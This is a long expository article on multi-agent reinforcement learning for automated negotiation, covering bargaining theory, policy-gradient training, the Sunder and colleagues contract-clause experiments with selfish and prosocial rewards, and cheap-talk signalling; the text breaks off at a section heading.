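# Training Negotiating Agents with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Bargaining, Communication Protocols and Exploitability

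## What problem does a learned negotiator face?

Automated negotiation uses computer programs to reach agreements on prices, shares of goods or contract terms. Both parties gain from making a deal but disagree about which deal is best, which game theorists call a mixed-motive setting. For a long time, designers wrote the programs' strategies by hand, as rules or mathematical models. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained the programs by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which two or more programs ("agents") bargain with each other thousands or millions of times. Each agent receives a numerical reward that depends on the deal it gets, and an algorithm adjusts the agent towards behaviour that has brought higher rewards. The early agents were small neural networks that exchanged offers or strings of symbols. In 2026, researchers also train large language models to haggle in ordinary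 English.

Much of the difficulty comes from bargaining itself rather than from neural networks, as even a negotiation over a single price shows.

### One price, two limits

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The seller can sell it on the open market for 1 dollar, and the buyer can buy the same rice there for 2 dollars. These are their reservation prices, the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. If they trade at a price p, the buyer gains 2 − p and the seller gains p − 1. The gains add up to 1 whatever the price, and this total is called the surplus. If the talks fail, each goes back to the open market and gains nothing, so the disagreement payoff is zero for both.

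Any price between 1 and 2 beats failure for both parties. Each of those prices is also Pareto-optimal, since moving it can help one side only by hurting the other. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out walking away and leaves the division of the dollar entirely open. The best-known answer to the question of division comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement payoffs. Here the product is

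(2 − p)(p − 1) = −p² + 3p − 2.

The Nash bargaining solution is the price p that maximizes the product of the buyer's and seller's gains. If the seller will accept no less than 1.00 and the buyer will pay no more than 2.00, this product is (p − 1)(2 − p). Its slope, 3 − 2p, is zero at p = 1.50, where the product is 0.25. At a price of 1.80, the product is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The solution therefore splits the surplus evenly, at the midpoint of the two reservation prices. If another trader offers the seller 1.40, the seller's reservation price rises to 1.40 and the solution moves to 1.70.

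Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. No available deal can be better for both parties than the solution, the solution must treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, and removing deals the parties would not have chosen must leave it unchanged. Rescaling either party's utility must not matter either, because its units are arbitrary. The proof rescales both utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available pair of gains can then sum to more than 2, because a mixture of such a pair with (1, 1) would have a larger product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region where (1, 1) is the only fair and efficient point, and removing the deals in that region that are not actually available leaves the solution unchanged.

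When parties negotiate over several goods, they can also fail to find the trades that would benefit them both. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter nine small objects without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. If Bill kept the ball, their total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack would gain only 4 and the product of their gains would fall from 60 to 56. Most of the possible swaps are worse for both men than either of these. Pareto-optimal deals are hard to reach when there are many items to divide, whereas any deal within the parties' limits is Pareto-optimal when they are only negotiating a price. Many of the experiments with trained agents involve many items.

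### What private limits cost

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences in full. Suppose instead that the rice seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2.50, and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A price of p earns p − 1 with probability (2.5 − p)/1.5. The expected profit is greatest at 1.75, where the chance of a sale is one half. A buyer with a limit of 2 accepts this price. A buyer with a limit of 1.60 refuses it, even though both parties would have gained from a sale at 1.30. The seller is still right to ask for 1.75, because a lower price would close more deals but earn less on average. This tension between claiming value and closing the deal also appears in current training results. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that imitating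 sample negotiations roughly doubled the share of the surplus that their language models took but led them to close fewer deals. Subsequent reinforcement learning recovered the lost deals but reduced the gain in share.

Better rules of bargaining can reduce this loss but cannot in general remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller whose private values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money. They proved that no rules can lead self-interested parties to trade in every case where the buyer values the good more than the seller does. A buyer with a high limit can always bargain as if the limit were low, and will do so unless the rules make honesty at least as profitable. The same is true of a seller with low costs. When both values are equally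 likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the rules would have to leave the two sides a combined gain of 1/3 on average to keep them honest, but making every worthwhile trade generates an average gain of only 1/6.

Without a subsidy, no rules can do better in this case than to produce a trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One simple game achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone), the seller asks two thirds of the seller's value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two thirds of the buyer's value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.50 then asks 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.70 bids 0.55, so they don't trade and lose the 0.20 they could have shared. Such lost deals make up about 44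 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but because each is small, they account for only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The condition about overlapping ranges affects how to interpret the experiments. In the rice scenario that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, the seller's limit lies between 1.20 and 2.10 and the buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00. A price of 2.10 suits every possible pair, so the theorem does not apply, and failing to reach a deal is always a failure by the negotiators. Bergemann and colleagues drew their limits so that no price suits both sides in about 35 per cent of cases, and walking away is the right result in those cases.

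Deadlines also distort bargaining. If both parties know which turn is the last, and no deal means no payoff, the side making the final offer can propose a tiny share that the other side must either accept or get nothing. A rice seller making the final offer who knew the buyer's limit would ask 1.99, and expecting to do so would have no reason to concede earlier. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, found that a fixed limit of ten turns let the agent that moved first wait out the talks and then make a lopsided offer. They removed this advantage by drawing the limit for each game at random, between 4 and 10 turns.

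### Learning from the outcome alone

A trained negotiator starts with none of this theory. Its policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe (its own values and the offers so far) and outputs a probability for each possible next action, such as asking 1.60 or accepting. It trains over many episodes, each a complete bargain. In the simplest setup, the agent receives a single number at the end of each episode, such as the seller's profit, or zero if there is no deal, and gets no feedback on which moves were good.

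The standard way to learn from so little is the policy gradient, and its basic form is an algorithm called REINFORCE. After an episode in which the agent took actions a₁, a₂ and so on in situations s₁, s₂ and so on, and ended with reward R, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η (R − b) Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ).

Here π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. The small number η scales the step. The sign of the step depends on R − b, where R is the reward and the baseline b is an estimate of the agent's usual reward. If a seller earns an average profit of 0.40, a sale at 1.70 that brings 0.70 is 0.30 above the baseline, so every move the seller made on the way becomes a little more likely. A sale at 1.10 brings only 0.10, so the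 same moves become less likely, even though the deal was better than none. Without the baseline, every profitable deal would strengthen the moves that led to it, and the algorithm would have to identify the better moves by how much each was strengthened. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one and the effects of subtracting a constant cancel out. It only reduces noise, as the derivation in Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows.

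A good deal also reinforces any mistake that came before it, because the same factor scales the update for every step of the episode. Agents unlearn these mistakes only through a great deal of repetition. Cao and colleagues trained theirs for 500,000 rounds of 128 games each, or 64 million games.

Repetition helps only if the agent keeps trying different things. A seller that discovers early on that asking 1.20 nearly always closes the deal will ask 1.20 more and more often, and may never find out that many buyers would have paid 1.60. Researchers therefore usually add an entropy bonus to the reward. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is greatest when all actions are equally probable and zero when one action is certain, so the bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability across its actions. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) traces the method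 to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. Researchers have to judge how large to make the bonus, because the agent settles early if it is too small and keeps making offers it has already found to be bad if it is too large.

### Two learners at once

All of this would also apply to a program that learned to sell to buyers with fixed habits, but in multi-agent training the buyer learns too. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the usual set-up, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment and has no access to the other's internal states. The buyer's response to an ask of 1.80 depends on its current policy, which changes with every update. The seller may spend ten thousand episodes learning that buyers accept 1.80 while the buyer spends the same episodes learning to refuse it. Each agent's experience therefore goes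 out of date, and most of the convergence guarantees for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer hold. The plain REINFORCE update ignores this, but some later methods, called opponent shaping, account for the other agent's learning when updating an agent's own policy.

The two learners can also settle on many different prices. Suppose the seller holds out for 1.90 and the buyer will pay at most 1.90. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true of 1.10 and every price in between. The learning rule does not favor any of these prices, so the one a pair settles on, and then treats as fixed, depends on the random starting weights and on which agent happened to stop conceding first.

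Most training of this kind is self-play: an agent practises against copies of itself, or against a partner that learns alongside it. Self-play is best known for its success in games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) attributes that success to these games having a single equilibrium. Two-player games of this type can in fact have several, but all are worth the same to each player, and a strategy from one is safe against a strategy from another. This is not guaranteed in games with common interests, where self-play tends to produce what *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) calls arbitrary conventions, habits that work only among agents that trained together.

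Researchers test for this weakness with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose the agents in one run settle on a price of 1.90 and those in another settle on 1.10. Every negotiation within each run succeeds, but when the seller from the first run meets the buyer from the second, the seller won't go below 1.90, the buyer won't go above 1.10, and they never trade. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, present cross-play as an easier substitute for trials with people, because if agents from two runs of the same method can't work together, agents from a different method, let alone humans, are unlikely to do better with either. Their evidence comes from purely cooperative games, where the agents want the same outcome. Bargainers have to agree on a convention even though each would gain from a different one, so there is little reason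 to expect them to find coordination easier.

### What counts as negotiating well

The most common measure is the agreement rate, or deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It can be calculated without knowing the agents' values, but it rewards agents for agreeing to anything. The share of Pareto-optimal deals corrects for that in bargains over many items, although it doesn't measure who got what. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter version, the optimality rate, which counts a deal only if it is Pareto-optimal and leaves both agents with a positive score.

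An agent's own score is its average payoff, often stated as a share of the surplus. The joint score is the sum of both agents' payoffs, which Cao and colleagues divide by the largest total possible with the given items, so a score of 1 means no value was wasted. When the agents bargain only over a price, every deal has a joint score of 1, whether the price is 1.05 or 1.95. An agent's own score changes with the price, but it depends on the partner as much as on the agent, so a high score may mean only that the partner was weak.

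Exploitability deals with the partner by assuming the worst one. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Reinforcement Learning* defines it for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ as

½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where J is the first player's expected reward, the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ that the first player could adopt, and the minimum over all policies π₂′ open to the second. It is half of what the two players could gain in total if each switched to the best reply to the other's present policy, and it is zero exactly when the pair is in equilibrium. A related quantity for games in general, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by such a switch. In bargaining that sum needs care, because a better reply may hurt nobody. If a seller insists on 1.90 and the buyer has been refusing anything above 1.80, the buyer's best reply is to give in, which earns the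 buyer 0.10 and the seller 0.90. A seller that accepts any price above 1 is in a different position: the best reply takes practically the whole dollar. To tell the two cases apart one has to know both what the best reply earns and what it leaves the agent. Finding the best reply is itself hard. The usual expedient is to freeze the agent and train a fresh opponent against it, and since that opponent may overlook a weakness, the result is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

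In experiments by Sunder and colleagues, agreement rate and deal quality rank two baselines in opposite order. Two agents decide which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each has private values for the clauses, some positive and some negative, and an agent accepts an offer by repeating it. In the first baseline, both agents choose at random how much of the other's offer to change. They agreed in 100 per cent of negotiations, because random changes eventually produce a repeated offer, but only 24.55 per cent of the deals met the optimality standard. In the second baseline, the agents follow a fixed script: each states its full wish list, and the one that spoke first then proposes whatever the two lists have in common. The scripted pair agreed in only 79.54 per cent of negotiations, but 70.39 per cent of its negotiations ended in an optimal deal. Its average score was 0.50 per agent,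 against 0.25 for random play, on a scale where about 0.70 each was attainable. These results measure the script only when both agents follow it. If the second agent accepts the final proposal without checking it, an opponent that knows the script can ignore the overlap and submit its own wish list again.

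## How do agents learn to bargain by exchanging offers?

The contract negotiators that Sunder and colleagues built in 2018 exchange only offers. Neither agent can explain, promise or threaten, so each can learn about the other's preferences only from the contracts the other proposes.

### Six clauses and thirty offers

Before each negotiation, each party receives its private values for the six clauses. These are nonzero whole numbers between −12 and 12, with the positive values adding up to 12 and the negative ones to −12. A party scores 12 if the contract contains exactly the clauses with positive values for it, −12 if it contains exactly those with negative values, and 0 if it contains all six or none.

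An offer is a string of six bits, one for each clause, where 1 means include and 0 means exclude. A coin toss decides which agent makes the first offer, and the agents then take turns. An agent accepts the other's offer by repeating it, and each party then scores the sum of its values for the included clauses. If no agent has accepted after 30 offers, the talks fail.

In their workshop slides, Sunder and colleagues give an example in which one party values six clauses at [3, −5, −3, −4, 6, 3] and the other values them at [3, 5, 4, −4, −1, −7]. The two agree on 101010, a contract with clauses one, three and five that is worth 6 points to each. Both parties like clause one and dislike clause four, so every Pareto-optimal contract includes clause one and leaves out clause four. They disagree about the other four. Of the 64 possible contracts, only four are Pareto-optimal and leave both parties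 with a positive score. These are worth 9 points to the first party and 2 to the second, 6 and 6, 4 and 7, or 1 and 11. The agents have to find these contracts and settle on one without knowing each other's values.

The fixed limit lets the opener make the last real proposal, because the thirtieth offer can only accept the twenty-ninth. The coin toss gives each agent this advantage half the time. The advantage probably matters little, since the trained pairs needed only 14 to 17 offers on average.

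### The network picks a number and a rule picks the clauses

In Sunder and colleagues' method, the network decides only how many bits of the partner's last offer to change. A fixed rule then changes the bits that raise the agent's own score the most, or lower it the least. This is a smaller task than composing an offer, which would require the network to choose among 64 contracts at every turn.

Their example is an agent with the values [2, −6, −2, −4, 7, 3] that receives the offer [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1]. Accepting would give it 2 − 6 − 2 + 3 = −3 points. Adding clause five would gain 7 points, dropping clause two would gain 6 and dropping clause three would gain 2. Any other change would lose points. If the network chooses three changes, the rule makes these three, and the counter-offer is worth 15 points more than the original, or 12. Applying the same rule to the other possible choices gives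 this list:

| Bits changed | Reply | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept) | 111001 | −3 |
| 1 | 111011 | 4 |
| 2 | 101011 | 10 |
| 3 | 100011 | 12 |
| 4 | 000011 | 10 |
| 5 | 000010 | 7 |
| 6 | 000110 | 3 |

The agent can concede by making only one or two changes, which leaves in place some of what the partner asked for. It can also concede by making four or more, which gives up points the partner had already offered. For example, the fourth change removes clause one, which the agent likes and the partner had included. Removing it only makes sense if the partner prefers to be without the clause, and the rule doesn't account for whether it does.

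The main benefit of the rule is a much smaller learning problem. With six clauses, the network chooses among seven numbers instead of 64 offers, and with 20 clauses it would choose among 21 instead of more than a million. Sunder and colleagues also expected the rule to make the agents better suited to negotiating with people, because without it a network might learn habits that work only with other programs.

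A good part of the agents' score comes from the rule itself. A contract made of six random bits is worth 0 points on average, because each party's values add up to zero. Yet the untrained agents in the RANDOM baseline score 0.25 each, on a scale where 12 points count as 1, so only the score above 0.25 can be credited to learning.

The drawback is that an agent can make only seven of the 64 possible replies to any given offer, because the network chooses only how many bits to change and the rule ranks the changes by the agent's own values alone. Even if the network could tell from the partner's offers that clause six is vital to the partner, it could not choose to concede clause six and hold firm on the others.

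### What the network receives and how it trains

At each turn, Sunder and colleagues' network receives the agent's own values, the partner's latest offer, the agent's previous offer, the turn number and a label, 0 or 1, for which of the two agents it is playing. It does not receive the partner's values. A two-layer network with 64 units per layer combines the agent's values with the partner's offer, then does the same with the agent's own previous offer. Two lookup tables turn the label and the turn number into 32 numbers each.

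The results go into a two-layer gated recurrent unit, a type of network that carries a memory (here 256 numbers) from one turn to the next. The memory helps because a single offer reveals little about what the partner wants. For example, if the partner puts clause six back every time the agent removes it, the partner probably wants that clause, but the agent can only notice this if it remembers the earlier offers. The last layer gives a probability for each possible number of changes. The agent samples from these probabilities during training and takes the most probable number in tests.

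Each agent i tries to maximise

Lᵢ = E[ Σₜ γ^(T−t) (rᵢ − bᵢ) ] + λ H[πᵢ].

Here rᵢ is the agent's final reward, bᵢ is the baseline (a running average of its past rewards), H is the entropy of its policy, T is the length of the negotiation, and t is the turn on which the agent made a move. The update is REINFORCE, as described in the previous section, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a move gets slightly less credit for the outcome the longer the negotiation continues after it. In a negotiation of 30 offers, the first move gets about three quarters as much credit as the last.

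Training runs for five epochs of 100,000 negotiations each, with an update after every negotiation. The entropy weight λ falls from 0.1 in the first epoch to 0.001 in the fifth, so the agents explore freely at first and less later. Half a million negotiations is a small number by the field's standards. Cao and colleagues' agents, which had to compose their proposals without the help of a rule, played 128 times as many games, although the games were different.

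Both agents also use the same weights, so a single network learns to play both sides. Only the label consistently distinguishes the two agents.

### Selfish and prosocial rewards

Sunder and colleagues give all the trained agents the same network, rule and protocol, and vary their behaviour only through the reward. A selfish agent receives the points it earns in the deal. A prosocial agent receives its points only if the deal meets the strict standard of the optimality rate, which requires the deal to be Pareto-optimal and both scores to be positive. It receives −0.5 for any other deal. Both kinds of agent receive −0.5 if the talks fail.

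In the example from the slides, if the other party accepted clauses one, five and six, the first party would score 12 points and the other party would lose 5. A selfish agent would receive a reward of 12 for this contract, while a prosocial agent would receive −0.5. The most a prosocial agent could earn is 9 points, from the contract that leaves its partner with 2, so it has no reason to prefer the even split of 6 and 6. The name "prosocial" is therefore somewhat misleading, because the agent still tries to get as much as possible for itself, provided the contract wastes nothing and the partner comes out ahead.

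Cao and colleagues use "prosocial" differently. They reward their prosocial agents with the sum of both parties' payoffs. Such an agent would give 12 points both to the contract worth 6 and 6 and to the one worth 1 and 11, and would rank both above the one worth 9 and 2.

Calculating the prosocial reward also requires both parties' private values, which determine whether a deal is Pareto-optimal. Neither party knows the other's values, but in a simulation with 64 contracts, a referee who knows both sets can easily check a deal against the alternatives. A company that trained its agent on real negotiations would not know its partners' values, so it could not calculate the reward.

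Each agent has either a prosocial (P) or a selfish (S) reward, so there are three ways to pair agents for training, which produce four kinds of agent. The first letter of each abbreviation gives the agent's own reward, and the second gives its training partner's. PP and SS agents trained with a partner that had the same kind of reward. In the mixed pair, the selfish agent is SP and the prosocial agent is PS.

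### How the pairs performed

After training, Sunder and colleagues tested each pair on 30,000 new negotiations. The table compares these pairs with the two untrained baselines, random play (RANDOM) and the wish-list script (COMMON). The attainable score of 0.70 per agent is half the average joint score of the best possible deals.

| Pair | Deals reached (%) | Optimal, of all talks (%) | Optimal, of deals reached (%) | Scores |
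|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 100 | 24.55 | 24.55 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| COMMON | 79.54 | 70.39 | 88.49 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| PP and PP | 96.24 | 82.33 | 85.55 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| SS and SS | 88.31 | 74.88 | 84.79 | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| SP and PS | 91.90 | 86.74 | 94.38 | 0.73 and 0.55 |

All three trained pairs beat both baselines on the overall share of optimal deals and on the joint score. The two prosocial agents together score 1.31 out of an attainable 1.40, the mixed pair 1.28 and the two selfish agents 1.23. The selfish agent in the mixed pair scores 0.73, more than the 0.70 each agent would get from an equal split of the best total.

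According to these scores, choosing a reward is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each pick a reward for their own agent and then train the agents together. If the other company's agent is prosocial, a selfish agent earns 0.73 and a prosocial one about 0.65. If the other agent is selfish, a selfish agent earns 0.54 or 0.69, an average of about 0.61, and a prosocial one earns 0.55. On average, each company does better with a selfish reward whatever the other chooses, but if both choose one, they earn less together than if neither had. The differences are modest, however, and the paper gives only one set of scores for each pair, so we can't tell how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

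Prosocial rewards had looked more promising in earlier work. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied games in which everyone does best by cooperating, but an agent that cooperates alone does badly. They found that making a single agent prosocial could bring the whole group to the better outcome and increase that agent's own long-run payoff. All the players in such a game want the same outcome, whereas contract bargaining has several optimal deals, each better for one side, and the prosocial agent in the mixed pair mostly ends up with the deals that are less profitable for it.

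Sunder and colleagues also checked whether the agents respond to their values or have just learned a routine. Each pair strongly preferred certain sequences of numbers, such as two changes, then two, then one. The researchers took each pair's 20 most common sequences and played each one through the whole test set, regardless of the agents' values. No sequence produced a higher share of optimal deals than the agents' own choices. That is evidence that the network adapts to its values, although this kind of test could miss a routine that did almost as well as the agents.

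### A clause that neither party wants

Oddly, the mixed pair reaches optimal deals more often than two agents that are both rewarded only for optimal deals. A transcript in the paper's appendix helps explain why. Agent A values the six clauses at [−6, 12, −1, −1, −3, −1] and agent B values them at [−2, −6, −1, −1, −2, 12], so A wants only clause two and B wants only clause six. A contract with just these two gives A 11 points and B 6. Adding clause four would lower each agent's score by a point.

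When both agents are prosocial, A opens with exactly that contract, 010001. B could accept it, but its network's output is to change two bits. Dropping clause two is the only change that benefits B. The rule requires a second change, so B also adds clause four, the change that harms B least, and counter-offers 000101.

A's network also chooses two changes. The first adds clause two. The second is a tie, since dropping either clause four or clause six would gain A one point. Dropping clause four would have restored the excellent contract that A started with, but the rule drops clause six, the only clause B wants. The agents go back and forth between these positions until A makes only one change, adding clause two. B accepts the resulting contract, 010101, which is worth 10 points to A and 5 to B, one point less for each than the opening offer.

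The network could not have avoided this by choosing a different number at A's final turn. One change leaves clause four in, two changes take clause six out, and three changes remove both. Because of how the rule breaks ties, none of the seven possible replies to B's offer is the best contract.

The appendix also shows the mixed pair negotiating with the same values. A is now the selfish agent and opens with 010101, the contract the prosocial pair settled on. B replies by changing five bits. After several more rounds, A changes three bits and proposes clause two alone, B adds clause six back, and A accepts. This deal, which leaves out clause four, is worth 11 and 6.

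Sunder and colleagues attribute the difference to the prosocial agents' willingness to offer clauses that cost them points. Two such agents may both accept a clause that is bad for both, whereas a selfish agent would refuse it. This can only be part of the explanation, because the selfish agent in the transcript proposes clause four itself, twice. Also, if one selfish agent in the pair were enough, two should do at least as well, but only 84.79 per cent of the selfish pair's deals are optimal, against 94.38 per cent of the mixed pair's.

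The penalties may account for the rest. On the scale of the reported scores, −0.5 equals a loss of 6 points. If training used the same scale, a selfish agent would do better to accept a contract that loses it 5 points than to let the talks fail. Such a contract counts as non-optimal, and two selfish agents have no other incentive to avoid it. A prosocial agent receives −0.5 either way, so it gains nothing by accepting a deal that leaves it worse off. In the mixed pair, the selfish agent therefore has a reason to resist every lost point, while the prosocial agent has a reason to resist any deal that leaves it worse off. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it fits the figures better than selfish refusals alone.

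The two prosocial agents still earn more in total. The optimality rate doesn't reflect this because it counts their deal worth 10 and 5 as a complete failure, although the deal delivers 15 of the 17 available points. The prosocial pair also fails to agree in under 4 per cent of negotiations, compared with about 8 per cent for the mixed pair, and each failure loses all 17 points. If the totals count failed talks as zero, the average completed deal is worth 1.36 to the prosocial pair and 1.39 to the mixed pair, so the prosocial pair earns more because it reaches agreement more often.

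### Why one of two selfish agents gives way

The two SS agents have the same reward, the same network and values drawn in the same way, yet one scores 0.69 and the other 0.54. Sunder and colleagues observe that two stubborn agents could never agree, so at least one has to compromise. This doesn't explain why the same agent compromises so often. Moving first can't be the reason, because a coin toss decides which agent does so.

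The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If the partner never yields, an agent earns −0.5 by holding out and whatever the partner has left for it by yielding. If the partner usually yields, holding out earns more. If the agent with label 1 happens to be a little firmer early in training, the agent with label 0 earns more by conceding, and the more it concedes, the more the other agent gains from being firm. The label doesn't affect the values or the rules, but it lets the shared network learn both a firm role and a yielding one.

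Kamp and Fish (2024) proved in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* that learning can produce very unequal bargains between equally placed parties. In one example, a firm and a job candidate divide a surplus in at most two rounds. The firm proposes first, and delaying agreement to the second round shrinks the surplus by 10 per cent. Both use a standard learning algorithm that favours the strategies that would have done best against the opponent's play so far. If shares come in sixteenths, a candidate initially willing to accept one sixteenth ends up with that share, while one that initially insists on fifteen sixteenths, and would counter by offering the firm almost nothing, ends up with fifteen sixteenths. The firm starts with the same strategy in both cases, so a lasting advantage can come from the candidate's starting strategy alone. The proof does not carry over directly to the contract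 negotiators, because the learners in the proof find out after each game what every alternative would have earned, which REINFORCE agents never do.

An unequal outcome is not inevitable. In the item-division game of Cao and colleagues, selfish agents that exchanged proposals received roughly equal shares on average over 20 training runs. However, this average can hide an advantage that goes to a different agent in each run. Sunder and colleagues report a single result, so they cannot say whether repeating the training would have produced the same gap, a gap in the other direction or none.

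Stubborn partners are also hard to learn from. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, note that programs entered in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest held since 2010, often hold out, each waiting for the other to concede. A learner facing such a program has to make a long series of offers that achieve almost nothing before it can make one that matters, and random experimentation rarely gets that far.

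### Freer networks and harder contracts

It is hard to tell how much the contract agents learned about negotiation, because the fixed rule chose which clauses to trade and left them to learn only when to demand more or less. Renting and colleagues describe several other learned negotiators that work similarly, with a network deciding how much value to demand and a hand-written procedure turning that demand into an offer. They object that such designs discard information that a network could use.

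Renting and colleagues' agent chooses whether to accept an offer and, if it doesn't, which option to propose on every issue. It represents the negotiation as a graph, with a node for each issue and each option, and uses the same weights for all nodes of the same type, so it can handle negotiations of different sizes. After two million training steps, it did well against simple opponents on new problems with between 200 and 1,000 possible outcomes each. When the researchers added the competition's 2022 entrants to both training and testing, it did much worse against all opponents, including the simple ones. They suspect that its summary of past offers, which records only the latest offers and how often each option has come up, gives it too little information about the kind of opponent it is facing.

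Designers still find the division useful. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that one of the two joint winners of the main league used reinforcement learning only to set how fast a conventional strategy concedes over time. The other winner searched a tree of possible future deals.

Another limitation of the contract game is that neither agent can switch to another partner. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market where agents can. Up to nine carriers negotiate prices with up to nine shippers at the same time, and a matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. One carrier is a trained policy that outputs a number between 0 (its worst acceptable price) and 1 (its target), which a formula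 converts into a price. It had trained only in one-to-one talks, so it had never dealt with a partner who might have a better offer. With equal numbers on both sides, it won a shipment in 62 per cent of cases. When carriers were scarce, the figure rose to 84 per cent and it earned more than any rival carrier. When shippers were scarce, the figure fell to 16 per cent because shippers could choose cheaper carriers.

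The contract game also assumes that the value of a clause never depends on the other clauses, which is seldom true of real contracts. A penalty for late delivery, for example, is worth little without a delivery date. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, also represent commitments as bits, but some goals in their games yield a reward only when every required commitment is in place, so a party may have to accept several losses in a row before it gains anything. The flipping rule of Sunder and colleagues would handle this badly. If two clauses were worth 10 points together but cost a point each alone, a rule that valued each change separately would rank both among the losses, and the network could not make it add them as a pair.

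## Does free talk help when interests conflict?

In Sunder and colleagues' contract game, agents can only make binding offers. People who bargain also say things that don't bind them. A rice seller may say the rice cost 1.80, and the buyer has no way to check. Economists call these non-binding, unverifiable messages cheap talk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out the formal version, in which each player learns its private information, sends a message that everyone can see, and then plays the original game. The messages don't directly affect payoffs, so they matter only if they change what the listener does. A seller whose rice cost 1.20 can just as easily say it cost 1.80, and a sensible buyer will allow for that.

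### How conflict blurs a message

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, complete honesty can be an equilibrium. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither can do better in any equilibrium than under "babbling", in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Most bargaining falls between these extremes, a case Sobel and Crawford (1982) analyzed in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

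Suppose a department knows how much money its project needs, an amount x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The finance office wants to grant exactly x, but the department wants x + b, where b measures the conflict between them. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the grant and the amount it wants. If b is 0.1, a department that needed 0.50 would report 0.60 to an office that believed its figure. An office that expected this would subtract 0.10, so the department would report 0.70. However much the office subtracts, the department gains by inflating its figure a little more, so exact reports can't be honest in equilibrium.

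A vaguer report can be honest because it leaves no room for small exaggerations. Suppose the department can say only "small" or "large", and the office takes "small" to mean a need below 0.30. The office then grants the average need in each range, 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". A department that needs exactly 0.30 wants 0.40, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it doesn't care which word it uses. One that needs 0.20 wants 0.30, so it does better by truthfully saying "small" than by saying "large" and getting 0.65.

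With more words, the same indifference must hold at every boundary. It follows that each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. For b = 0.1, three ranges would have widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1, so two words are the most that can work. The theorem as Columbia University lecture slides give it is that there is an equilibrium for every number of ranges up to some maximum. The maximum for this example, and the share of the office's squared error that the best equilibrium removes compared with no talk at all, are as follows:

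| Conflict b | Most words that can work | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Talk can therefore convey some information when interests partly conflict, but it becomes worthless well before they are completely opposed. The department is also worse off when it can't communicate fully. With b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.04 with two words, but would be 0.01 if it always told the exact truth and the office believed it. The department would gladly promise to be honest, but the promise would also be cheap talk, so the office would have no reason to believe it.

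How much free talk helps in bargaining depends on what the parties might tell each other. A seller's claims about its costs are not very credible, because the seller nearly always gains by overstating them. When the parties are dividing several kinds of goods, a party may also want to say which kind it values most, and that can help both sides. Cao and colleagues used a game with several kinds of goods.

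### Peppers, cherries and strawberries

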